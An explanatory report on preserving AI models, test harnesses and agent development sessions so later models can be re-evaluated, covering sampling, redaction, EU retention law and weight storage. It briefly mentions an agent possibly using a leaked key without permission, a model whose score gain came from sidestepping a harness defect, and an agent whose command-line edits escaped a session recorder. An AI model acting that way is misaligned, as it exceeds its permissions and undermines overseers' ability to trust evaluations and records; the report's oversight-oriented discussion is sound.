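# Preserving AI models, test harnesses and development sessions for later re-evaluation

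## What has to be saved, and what a later evaluator can do with it

AI developers increasingly use AI models to build AI. An agent, a language model that works in a loop and calls tools such as a file reader, a command line or a web search, may write training code, find out why a run crashed or analyse an experiment. Archiving such work means saving a piece of it with enough of its surroundings that someone can re-examine or rerun it after the model and the software around it have gone out of use. The main reason to do so is to allow comparison over time, since an evaluator may want to know how good the old work was and whether a later model (a successor) would do it better.

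Suppose that in the spring of 2026 an engineer notices that each time a training run restarts from a checkpoint, the loss, which measures the model's error, drops more than it should. She gives the problem to a coding agent. The agent reads the repository, searches the web and opens three pages: the data-loading library's documentation, a thread in its bug tracker and a blog post by someone with the same problem. It works out that the loader goes back to the start of the data at every restart, so the model trains again on examples it has already seen. The agent changes eleven lines, the tests pass and the engineer merges the fix. A year later, someone at the company asks whether the current model would have done better, for example by finding the cause sooner or noticing that two earlier runs had the same fault.

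The eleven lines are not enough to answer that question. The answer depends on six things, and each one that is lost leaves a different part of the question unanswerable.

The transcript records, in order, the run's inputs, the model's outputs, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Without it, an evaluator can see the fix but cannot tell whether the agent reasoned its way to the cause or copied the remedy from the blog post. The outcome has to be saved separately, because an agent's closing message is unreliable evidence of what it did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the training bug, the outcome is the state of the repository afterwards and the behaviour of the next restarted run.

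The development context is all the code, data, documents, earlier messages and web results the agent could draw on at that moment. Here it includes the repository at the right commit, the installed version of the library, the logs of the odd runs and the three pages as they read at the time. Without it, a successor faces a different problem. If the library's maintainers have since documented the fault, the successor will find the answer in the manual and seem more capable than it is. A list of the agent's tools is not a substitute for the context. Cohen (2026), in *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save*, notes that in scientific work done with AI, a list of the databases a model could search gives only an overview of what a scientist may have consulted. Repeating the search does not recover the context either, since Cohen found that Claude, Anthropic's model, returned different articles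 for identical queries.

The harness is the software around the model in a task: prompts, tools, limits, execution environment and grading code. The grader is the part that scores a result, and it can be a program, a person or another model. (Anthropic's guide separates the "agent harness", which lets a model act, from the "evaluation harness", which runs and scores tests; "harness" covers both here.) Without the harness, an evaluator cannot tell what caused a difference in scores. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's blog post, describes a newer model that seemed to have improved at writing database queries. The model had started adding LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a query returns, and these happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once an Anthropic engineer repaired the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. An evaluator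 who had the two scores but not the harness would have credited the model with the improvement.

The remaining things to save are the weights and the inference stack. The weights are the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, determine how it responds. The inference stack is the hardware, numerical code and serving software that turn weights and input into output. A later evaluator needs both to run the old model again. Otherwise, its record on this bug is a single attempt, which is a poor guide to how often it would succeed. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will pass three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. The old agent fixed the bug once, but its success rate could be 90% or 20%. A successor that succeeds 60% of the time would be worse than the old agent in the first case and much better in the second.

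An archived sample is one saved piece of work with its transcript, outcome, development context and harness, plus a pointer to the weights. A pointer is enough because thousands of samples can share one copy of the weights.

### Re-grading, replay and re-execution

The least demanding way to use a sample is to score its transcript and outcome again, which doesn't require running an agent. This is useful because graders often make mistakes that are only discovered later. For example, τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, marked Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model as failing a flight-booking problem when it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer. An evaluator who had kept only the score could not correct it. For the training bug, re-grading could establish whether the agent's fix was complete and whether its report to the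 engineer was accurate, but not what any other model would have done.

In replay, the evaluator gives a successor model the same task and feeds it the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again. If the model asks for the library's documentation, it receives the page as the original agent saw it. This method needs few resources and doesn't touch any live system. But a different model will soon request a web page that the original agent never opened or a test that it never ran, and the archive may have no result to return.

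Replay is therefore most reliable over short distances from a decision point, a moment in a saved session from which another model can continue. Anthropic did something close to this in *When AI builds itself*, an account of how far its own models now carry out its research. From real sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing, the company picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons, against 51% for the older Opus 4.5. In these moments the human had chosen badly; on 127 others, where the human's move was strong,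 the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The design needs little beyond good transcripts, but the suggested steps were not carried out, so the results don't show where they would have led.

Answering the engineer's question in full requires re-execution, which means running the model and its tools again in a restored environment, where commands really run and tests really pass or fail. Sometimes this is impossible. Anthropic describes an incident much like the training bug but far larger, in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude had access to the cluster but little other information. It tried one environment setting at a time, identified an obscure debugging flag as the trigger, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. To re-execute that session, an evaluator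 would need a cluster in the same broken state, and no company will keep one. An archive might be able to hold the reproduction of the crash for a successor to work on, but that would be an easier problem because most of the search would already be done.

| Part of the archive | Re-grading | Replay | Re-execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Needed | Needed, as the source of tool results | Needed for the starting point and for comparison |
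| Outcome | Needed | For comparison | For comparison |
| Development context | As much as the grader needs to judge the work | What the original agent saw | All of it, in working order |
| Harness | The old grader, for comparing old and new scores | Prompts, tool descriptions, limits and grader | All of it, including the execution environment |
| Original weights | Not needed | Only for running the old model again | Only for running the old model again |
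| Inference stack | Not needed | Only for running the old model again | Only for running the old model again |

Benchmark maintainers already rank their options in a similar way. *Continuous Benchmarks*, from the team behind the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, advises other teams to "reuse, regrade, and rerun trials as necessary, in that order". If a correction to the benchmark does not meaningfully affect scores, the old results stand. If it changes only the grading code, and that code ran in a separate container from the agent, the maintainers can re-grade the saved files without paying for new runs. If it changes the agent's environment significantly, they have to run the agents again. A benchmark team can usually do this because most of the models on its leaderboard are still in service, but an archivist cannot count on that.

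### How the material disappears

All six parts are lost unless somebody acts to keep them. The best-known losses are hosted models, which run only on their developers' servers. ChatGPT launched in 2022 on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. As Vale points out in the 2025 essay *AI Model History is Being Lost*, the public can no longer use that model, so no independent researcher can run a new benchmark on it. Companies withdraw models because better ones exist, because hosting old ones takes money and computing power, and because an old model with weak safeguards, or a tendency to reproduce copyrighted text, is a liability. Services that sit between models and users also close. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) learned that GitHub had shut down GitHub Models, which gave programs a single interface to many companies' models, only when one of his automated jobs failed. Companies sometimes reverse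 a withdrawal. *On model weight preservation*, by Haggstrom, recalls that OpenAI retired GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 and brought it back after a public outcry. The people who protested were attached to the model's personality. Haggstrom also mentions the loss to researchers who need old models to measure the rate of progress, but they are a smaller group.

The loss of a harness is less noticeable, and good practice causes it as much as neglect does. Developers fix bugs, reword prompts and add tools, and each change overwrites the previous version unless they store every version under its own number. A harness can also contain a lot of material. Terminal-Bench shows a "median" task from its version 3.0 with 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, not counting the operating system and other software it runs on. Session logs last only as long as a provider's retention period or a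 user's disk. AI Productivity, a small trade site, reports that a developer at the email-group service Groups.io solved a recurring calendar bug with Claude's help. When the bug came back, the session was gone, and he had to work out the solution again from partial memory. Web pages also change without notice, and that alone could spoil the comparison in the training-bug case.

Vale found only one earlier discussion of the problem worth mentioning, an article by Johnson and Obradovich (2024) on new methods for deprecating AI systems. As Vale reports it, they proposed that commercial developers should face no penalties for keeping outdated models accessible, and that a developer could deploy an old model on request at the user's expense. The price would also discourage people with no good reason to use one. Alternatively, they suggested that a public body or third party could host the old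 models and benefit from economies of scale, or that developers could release them openly. Vale finds these proposals reasonable but mostly unrealistic, because companies have little incentive to expose their old failures, a paid scheme would favour the rich and let a company turn away an unfriendly journalist, and demand would probably not cover the cost of a shared host. Open release would be best for preservation, in Vale's view, but it could give competitors whatever is still valuable in an old model.

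Anthropic promised to preserve its models' weights in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), and in January 2026 Claude Opus 3 became the first model retired through the full process under those commitments. Preserving the weights does not guarantee access to the models, and the company's help page *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* still gives maintenance overhead and limited capacity as reasons for not keeping past models publicly available. Claude Science, Anthropic's application for researchers, stores each result with the code that produced it, the environment it ran in and the conversation history. Cohen approves of this but doubts that anyone will be able to recreate such a workbench in five years. Libraries have kept old software usable by emulating old machines or converting files to new formats, but neither method obviously works for a very large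 model that nobody outside the company can download.

The 2024 proposals, as Vale describes them, also leave a gap for re-evaluation, since they cover only the model. If OpenAI restored every model it ever retired, an evaluator could ask them new questions but could not repeat last year's debugging session, because the repository, the prompts and the three web pages would still be missing.

### Why AI development work

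Agent sessions from AI development are especially worth archiving, partly because models now do so much of the work. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate for research and development as a whole.

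Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out work such as choosing which research ideas to pursue. It also notes a lack of data on how often errors introduced by AI get past human reviewers. A store of real sessions would provide evidence on both. Sessions are easier to collect from agents than from human researchers because, as Chan and colleagues observe, agents leave extensive logs.

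Outsiders currently depend on what companies choose to release, which is "patchy" according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, unusually deep access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That reason should weaken as the methods age, and an archive would let evaluators return to the evidence once it has. Some of the models involved are never released to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the recent acceleration is clear only if unreleased internal models are counted. If their developer does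 not save samples of these models' work, no one else can.

Saved models and sessions can also help answer questions that nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three quantities that reflect the concerns of 2026: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. Vale expects researchers to discover traits in future models that they will want to look for in old ones. One reason, given by a commenter on the forum version of Vale's essay, is that many theories of why AI systems might come to pursue the wrong goals predict how models should differ from one another, and testing those predictions requires old models as well as new ones. When someone proposes a new measurement, a company can apply it to past work only if it has kept the sessions.

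## Choosing a representative sample of development sessions

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. A company might keep every transcript, but it can hardly keep a restorable environment for every session, so an archive has to hold a sample. Later evaluators will want to use the sample to describe the work as a whole, for example to say that "agents finished 60% of what people gave them". The archivist's decisions before saving anything determine whether the sample can support such statements.

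### The population and the unit

The population is all the work that the sample stands for. For its September 2026 measurements, Anthropic used a different population for each quantity. To measure how much of its research AI performs, the company counted tasks. To measure oversight, it analysed more than a billion decisions that agents made in August, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. To measure resources, it counted the computing power used in one week of July.

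The success rate can change a great deal depending on whether sessions are counted equally or weighted by the computing power they used. Suppose that 1% of sessions consume half of all the computing power, and that these large sessions succeed 30% of the time while the rest succeed 60% of the time. The success rate is 59.7% when counted by session and 45% when weighted by computing power. The first figure measures how a typical request turns out, and the second measures what the company gets for its spending. A plain random draw of 2,000 sessions would include only about 20 of the large ones, so an archivist who expects questions about spending can instead select sessions with probability proportional to the computing power they used.

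Counting sessions by the computing power they used also makes omissions easier to catch. Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. If the sessions on a company's list account for only two thirds of the computing power its agents used, the list is incomplete.

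Measuring how much of the work AI does requires a sample of all tasks, including those nobody gave to an agent. A sample of agent sessions, however large, leaves those tasks out.

An archivist can sample only from a list of sessions, so any session missing from the list cannot be selected. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a single month of transcripts from seven technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The paper's author notes that this leaves out other coding agents and chat interfaces. That is acceptable in an exploratory study, but an archive built from such a list would describe only seven people's use of one tool.

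The unit of sampling can be a message, a session or a project. Messages work well for comparing next steps from a decision point, but a message has no outcome of its own, and it may not be clear who wrote it. METR found that when people use an agent to start further agent sessions, the instructions the model writes can look just like human ones. Projects have the outcomes that a company cares about most, but they run for weeks, cost a lot to restore and are few in number.

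Sessions are a workable compromise as the sampling unit. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the user sends about four prompts in a typical Claude Code session, and each prompt sets off around ten actions. But where a session starts and ends is partly arbitrary. *RECAP* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for recording programming work done with AI, counts a new session after 30 minutes of inactivity, and a longer gap would have produced fewer and longer sessions. Agents also delegate work to sub-agents, sometimes dozens of tasks at a time. If each sub-agent's run counts as a session, a few big jobs can fill the sample. It is safer to treat the top-level session and everything it started as one unit, and to record which project it belonged to.

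### The random draw

A random draw gives every session a known chance of selection that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. The archivist can use a keyed hash, a function that turns each session's identifier into a random-looking number that is always the same for the same key. To keep about 2,000 sessions out of a million, the archivist keeps those whose numbers fall in the lowest 0.2% of the range. Anyone with the key can later check that the right sessions were kept. An outsider should choose the key after the company has fixed the list of sessions, because a company that chose its own key could try several and keep the most flattering sample. The evaluators Anthropic plans to embed from several outside organisations could do this, since they are to have about the same access as its internal risk teams.

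Sessions that someone picks afterwards because they were impressive or alarming cannot be used to estimate how often a behavior occurs. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination and sends the 50 or so with the highest priority to human reviewers. If the reviewers found real misconduct in 30 of the 50, that would not mean that 60% of the marked transcripts contained misconduct, because the system chose those 50 for looking the worst. Weighting the results cannot correct this, because the rest of the marked transcripts had no chance of reaching a reviewer.

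The same problem limits Anthropic's comparison of next steps in *When AI builds itself*. The model won 64% of the time at moments when the researchers took a detour, and about 20% of the time when they made a strong move. Even if these two kinds of moments covered all of the company's research, the model's overall win rate would be 24% if detours made up a tenth of the moments and 42% if they made up half. Because the moments were hand-picked, they give no information about how common detours were.

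Hand-picked sessions are still worth saving, because one session is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and a known failure makes a good test for a successor. These sessions belong in a separate collection that is left out when calculating any rate.

### Strata and weights

A plain random sample captures very few of the rare sessions that people most want to study. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 sessions a month, and a monitor flags 0.5% of them, or 5,000, as possibly harmful. A random sample of 2,000 sessions would contain about 10 flagged ones, though by chance it could easily contain 5 or 15. If 2 of the 10 succeeded at their task, the estimated success rate among flagged sessions would be 20%, give or take about 25 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be of much use.

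The archivist can fix this by dividing the population into groups, called strata, and drawing from each separately. The sample could still total 2,000, with 1,500 unflagged sessions and 500 flagged ones. Flagged sessions would then make up 25% of the sample instead of 0.5%, so the evaluator has to correct for that with weights. A session's weight is N/n, where N is the number of sessions in its stratum and n is the number drawn from it. The weight is the number of sessions in the stratum that each saved one represents. Suppose 60% of the unflagged sessions in the sample succeeded and 20% of the flagged ones did.

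| | Unflagged | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the month (N) | 995,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sessions saved (n) | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Weight (N/n) | about 663 | 10 | |
| Successes in the sample | 900 (60%) | 100 (20%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Estimated successes in the month | 597,000 | 1,000 | 598,000 (59.8%) |

Someone who ignored the weights would report a success rate of 50%, almost ten points too low. The weighted estimate is 59.8%. Its margin of error, at the usual 95% level, comes from adding up each stratum's uncertainty in proportion to the square of its share of the population:

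1.96 × √(0.995² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,500 + 0.005² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 500) ≈ 0.025

So the overall rate is 59.8%, give or take 2.5 points. A plain random sample of the same size would have had a slightly smaller margin, about 2.1 points, but its margin for flagged sessions would have been about 25 points instead of 3.5.

The formula assumes that the sessions are independent of one another, but sessions from the same project usually are not. If an engineer's repository has a broken test suite, it will hinder all her agents. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sampled sessions per project and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If 2,000 sessions drawn at random came from 200 projects, ten from each, and ρ were 0.2, the factor would be 2.8. The sample would then be only as precise as about 714 independent sessions, and its margin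 of error would grow from 2.1 points to 3.6. An evaluator can make this correction only if the archive records each session's project. Anthropic similarly adjusted for repeated use by the same person in its study of Claude Code.

Even a well-designed sample provides little information about very rare events outside the flagged stratum. If evaluators find no serious misconduct in the 1,500 unflagged sessions, the standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit of 3/1,500, or 0.2%, on its rate, so the month could still include almost 2,000 such sessions. The flag also has to mean the same thing from one month to the next. If the company updates its monitor, the flagged stratum changes, so the archive needs to record the monitor's version. It also needs the counts N for every stratum, because the weights can't be computed without them.

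Stratifying by type of work is also useful because the mix changes quickly. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%. Suppose an agent succeeds at 50% of fixes and 65% of everything else throughout this period. Its overall success rate would rise by about two percentage points because fixes made up a smaller share of its work. With separate strata, an evaluator can compare results on the same type of work.

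### When to save

The best time to save a session's environment is at the start, before the agent changes anything, but nobody knows then whether a monitor will flag the session. Anthropic runs some of its monitors before an agent acts and others after the work is over, so the repository may have changed by the time a session is flagged. A practical solution is to save in two steps. The company can first keep a light record of every session for a few weeks, containing the transcript, the repository's commit, the identifiers of the software images and whatever the tools returned. Once the monitors have finished, the archivist draws the sample and turns the chosen records into full archived samples. The company can then count the remaining records and delete them.

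Long sessions are more likely than short ones to be running at any given moment, so the archivist should not simply take the sessions in progress as the sample. If 90% of sessions last ten minutes and 10% last ten hours, about 87% of those in progress at any moment will be ten-hour sessions.

### How Anthropic sampled its own research

The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic published in September 2026, is a large attempt to sample AI development work. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3 AI collaborates with people, and at AL4 it leads, doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

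According to IT之家, Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and used the sample to draw up about 15,000 model-development tasks. It arranged these in a multi-level tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels (AL). By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

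The precision of the estimate depends on how many of the tasks count as independent observations. For 15,000 independent tasks, a share of 26% has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. If tasks in the same detailed category tend to get the same rating, the effective sample size is closer to 378, the number of categories, and the margin is over 4 points. Neither margin includes errors from the source material. Work that leaves no written record cannot enter the sample, and people probably write more about tasks that involve discussion than about routine tasks that an agent completes without it. The task list also dates from July. If Anthropic rated February's work against the same list, the comparison omits kinds of work that had disappeared by the summer.

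An outsider who wanted to repeat the rating would need more than the tree. 박정환 lists two requirements: a method that companies share, and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. The check matters because a Claude model was grading the contribution of Claude models. The outsider would also need the rule for drawing records, the task descriptions or a random part of them, the evidence that Claude had gathered on each task, the judge's instructions and exact version, and the weight of each task in the total. A different judge could then rate the same evidence, and the outsider could see how much the 26% figure changed. The judge would still be rating descriptions of work, so an evaluator would need the sessions themselves to find out whether a successor could do more of it.

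Anthropic's study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people, but it published only statistics about them. The researchers used models to classify each session from its transcript by the kind of work, the user's apparent expertise and whether the work succeeded. They then compared the labels with automatically recorded data, which showed changes in, for instance, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code. The examples in the report are paraphrased and condensed, and many come from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions.

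This protects users well and supports more precise rates than any runnable archive could, but it leaves nothing to re-run. Its results are also hard to revise. Managers had the highest rate of "verified" success, slightly above that of software engineers. Anthropic suspects this is partly because managers more often confirm in writing that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success. An evaluator with the sessions could drop written confirmation from the definition and score them again, which is impossible with only the published rates. The study also excludes non-interactive use, where agents run without a person in the conversation. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and it may be the most interesting part for AI development.

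### Recording sessions as they happen

Whole sessions have to be recorded as they happen, because ordinary records are not enough to reconstruct them. A chat log contains the AI's proposals and a version history contains the resulting code, but the two share no identifiers, and a single commit may combine hours of work and dozens of prompts. Two research tools try to solve this problem for GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in the code editor VS Code.

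He and colleagues built RECAP, which keeps a hidden copy of the programmer's workspace and commits every saved change to it, along with snapshots of unsaved edits at least every 30 seconds while the programmer is typing. It also collects Copilot's chat files, which include the exact text the AI proposed to insert and the intended file. RECAP then compares that text line by line with changes made in the next five minutes, allowing approximate matches because programmers reformat and adjust what they accept. If a large block of new code matches nothing, or appears faster than 100 words a minute, the software marks it as probably coming from elsewhere.

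RECAP produces a timeline that a researcher can step through. He et al. call this replay, but it doesn't run a model. In a two-week university assignment with 41 students, RECAP recorded 2,034 prompts and 8,239 code changes. One student pasted the same error into the chat three times in 11 minutes, as each superficial fix led back to it. In the chat log alone, these exchanges would look like three answered questions.

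*FlightRecorder* (Dick, Bliem and colleagues, 2026) identifies AI edits more directly, by reading Copilot's own log instead of guessing from the text. It takes a snapshot whenever the log shows an edit by the agent or an inline suggestion that the programmer accepted. It does not link an edit to its prompt, but it stores the request's identifier so that a researcher can make the link later.

Neither tool records all of a programmer's work. Twelve of the 41 students in the RECAP trial left no chat data because they used AI elsewhere, such as ChatGPT in a browser. FlightRecorder cannot record inline suggestions that the programmer rejects. It records an agent's edits before the programmer has reviewed them, so researchers have to infer rejections from later snapshots. Programmers also start and stop FlightRecorder themselves, so they can leave out work they would rather not show.

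In the FlightRecorder trial, the recorder missed one agent's edits for half an hour because the agent changed files through the command line instead of the editor's own tool. Dick and colleagues think this probably happened because the group was using the weakest model available, which did not follow Copilot's instructions for using tools. This gap is more worrying than the others for an archive that will compare models, because a recorder with this fault loses the most data where a model performs badly, which would make weak models look better than they are.

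Both tools preserve the conversation and the code, and RECAP's chat files also contain terminal commands and their exit codes. To produce an archived sample, an archivist would still have to add the installed packages, the services the code called and a pointer to the exact weights, since a model's name in a log file may refer to several versions.

### Secrets, personal data and deletion

Complete recordings create a different problem, because development sessions contain passwords and access keys, customers' data, colleagues' names and remarks, and unreleased research. The web pages in them also raise copyright questions. An archivist can leave a session out, remove parts of it or restrict who sees it, but leaving out sessions or removing parts of them changes what the sample represents.

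Leaving sessions out does the most damage. The resulting bias equals the share of sessions lost multiplied by the difference in success rate between the kept and lost sessions. Suppose the invented company drops the 10% of unflagged sessions in which a scanner finds a secret, and only 40% of those succeeded. The estimate for the stratum then rises from 60% to 62.2%, the success rate of the remaining sessions. That error is nearly as large as the margin of 2.5 points, and unlike the margin, it does not shrink as the sample grows. Such an error is plausible because keys turn up mostly in sessions that deploy or configure software, which is different work from writing code and has become more common.

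It is better to replace a secret than to drop the session that contains it. The replacement has to be the same everywhere in the transcript, the repository and the logs, or the agent's steps will no longer make sense. For re-execution, it also has to be in a valid format and work with a stand-in for the real service. Scanners miss some secrets and flag some strings that aren't secrets. If a scanner mistakes a package's checksum for a key and replaces it, the installation will fail, and evaluators will blame the successor model that attempts the task. If the original agent found a leaked key and used it without permission, careless redaction can hide the misuse and make an alarming session look routine.

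Personal data is harder to remove because it has no fixed format. RECAP hashes user identifiers before anything leaves the programmer's computer, but anyone with a list of the users can hash each name and look for matches, unless the tool mixes in a secret value first. FlightRecorder can export a copy that replaces authors' names with stable placeholders throughout the history, so a researcher can still tell that two edits had the same author. It also replaces file paths, which protects the developer's identity but may break scripts that depend on them. Neither measure removes what people typed about themselves or others in the conversation. Sessions that involve human feedback or user research contain many such details, and if an archivist leaves them out as too risky to keep, the sample will underrepresent that part of AI development.

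Deletion requests keep arriving after a sample is chosen and can bias it. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased. There is an exception for archives and research where erasure would seriously impair the purpose, but a company may not want to rely on it. People are probably more likely to request deletion of sessions that went badly or embarrassed them, and older samples have been exposed to requests for longer. If failed sessions are deleted at a steady rate, last year's agents will look better than they were, and a successor's improvement over them will look smaller than it is.

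An archivist can limit the damage by recording each missing session's stratum, its month and the reason it is missing, without anything that identifies a person. Evaluators can then work out how much the missing sessions could change a result. In the example with the secrets, successes among the kept sessions make up 56% of the whole stratum, so the true success rate lies between 56%, if all the lost sessions failed, and 66%, if they all succeeded. METR did something similar when Anthropic redacted its assessment, by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Restricting access avoids most of these losses. The company keeps the full session in encrypted form, lets a few evaluators work on it inside its own systems and gives everyone else the redacted copy.

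### What the law requires companies to keep

Two retention rules in the EU's AI Act seem relevant. Under Article 18, the provider of a high-risk AI system must keep its documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. This covers the technical documentation, the provider's quality management records, the decisions of the bodies that assess such systems, and the declaration that the system conforms to the Act. Under Article 19, the provider must keep any automatically generated logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

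Neither rule applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Even then, most AI development work will fall outside these rules. A coding agent that debugs training runs is not normally a high-risk system, and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market. Where the rules do apply, the logs are meant to help providers and authorities identify risks and monitor how a system operates, not to support re-evaluation, so they need not contain everything the model read. The technical documentation must include signed test reports and a description of how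 the provider built the system. But neither article requires the provider to keep the weights, the harness or a working environment, or to draw a random sample. A provider could comply by keeping the documentation for ten years and deleting its logs after six months, where that period suits the system's purpose, even if nobody could still run the system.

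## Keeping model weights so that they can be run again

Without a legal duty to preserve old models, whether anyone can run one again depends mostly on what its developer decided to store. The weights are the part of the archive that nobody can rebuild, because training the model again would be very expensive and would produce a different model. But the weights are only a long list of numbers, and an evaluator needs several other things to get an answer to a prompt from them.

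### What belongs in the deposit

| Item | What it is | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint | The saved state of the weights at one point in training | An evaluator may run a sibling of the model that did the work |
| Tokenizer and chat template | The rules that turn messages into the units of text a model takes as input, and its output back into text | The model receives garbled or unfamiliar input |
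| Architecture code | The calculations that use the weights | Nobody knows what to do with the numbers |
| Numerical precision | The number of bits the deployed model used for each weight and calculation | Outputs shift, usually slightly |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that specialise a general model | The evaluator tests the general model instead |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the provider puts before the user's messages | The model may be more or less cautious, or use its tools differently |
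| Sampling settings | The temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word), the output limit and any limit on reasoning | Answers become more or less random, or stop early |
| Safety filters | Separate programs that block or change some inputs and outputs | The old model seems to comply with requests that the public service refused |
| Serving software | The programs that load the weights, group requests and run the calculations | Engineers have to rewrite it, and the results change slightly |

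One model name can cover several versions, some of which may exist for only a week inside the company. Each archived sample should therefore record both the model's name and a hash of its weight files, a short fingerprint computed from their contents.

Developers often serve a model at a lower precision than they trained it. They may train with two bytes per weight, then compress the weights to one byte or less to make the model cheaper to run. If only the larger file survives, the evaluator will test a slightly different model from the one originally used. This can happen with public weights too, since two hosting companies may serve the same model at different precisions.

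Serving software probably ages fastest. It depends on drivers and libraries for particular chips, and after some years there may be no working machine that can run it. A sensible precaution is to include a simple, slow implementation of the model that doesn't rely on any one type of chip. The deposit should also include a few hundred prompts, with the deployed model's answers and the probabilities it gave them, so that engineers who rebuild the software can check that they have the right model.

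Public promises to preserve models are less detailed than this. Anthropic names only the weights and the records of its interviews with retiring models. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the welfare of AI systems, treats the phrase in its title as shorthand that also covers the architecture and the inference code. That is a natural reading, but Anthropic's wording would still allow a company to delete its old serving code.

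### Storing a model and serving it

A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. Amazon's cheapest archive storage costs about $1 per terabyte per month, so one copy costs about $24 a year, and three copies in different places cost about $72. Retrieval takes hours and costs extra, which hardly matters for a file that someone may want once in five years. Ordinary cloud storage, which servers can read immediately, costs over twenty times as much, but still only about $550 a year per copy.

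To answer requests, the same model has to be held in the memory of AI chips. Sixteen chips with 192 GB each would hold the weights and leave about 1 TB for the conversations in progress. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, keeping the model available all year costs about $420,000, more than 17,000 times the cost of storing one copy. That pays for only one running copy, which can serve a modest number of users. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them publicly available rises roughly in proportion to the number it serves.

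An evaluator needs the old model for only part of the year, though. Running the archived weights on rented chips for a week would cost about $8,000, and the engineers' time to get everything working might well cost more. A company that can't justify serving an old model to the public can still afford to store it and run it occasionally.

### Why the same weights can give different text

Restoring the whole deposit doesn't guarantee the same output. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities that the model computes. An evaluator can remove this randomness by fixing the seed of the random number generator, or by setting the temperature to zero so that the software always picks the most likely token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that controlling the sampling still leaves differences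 in the numbers the model computes.

These differences begin with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders.

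Thinking Machines Lab points out that a chip can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and give exactly the same result. It therefore rejects the popular explanation that language models' results vary because a chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions.

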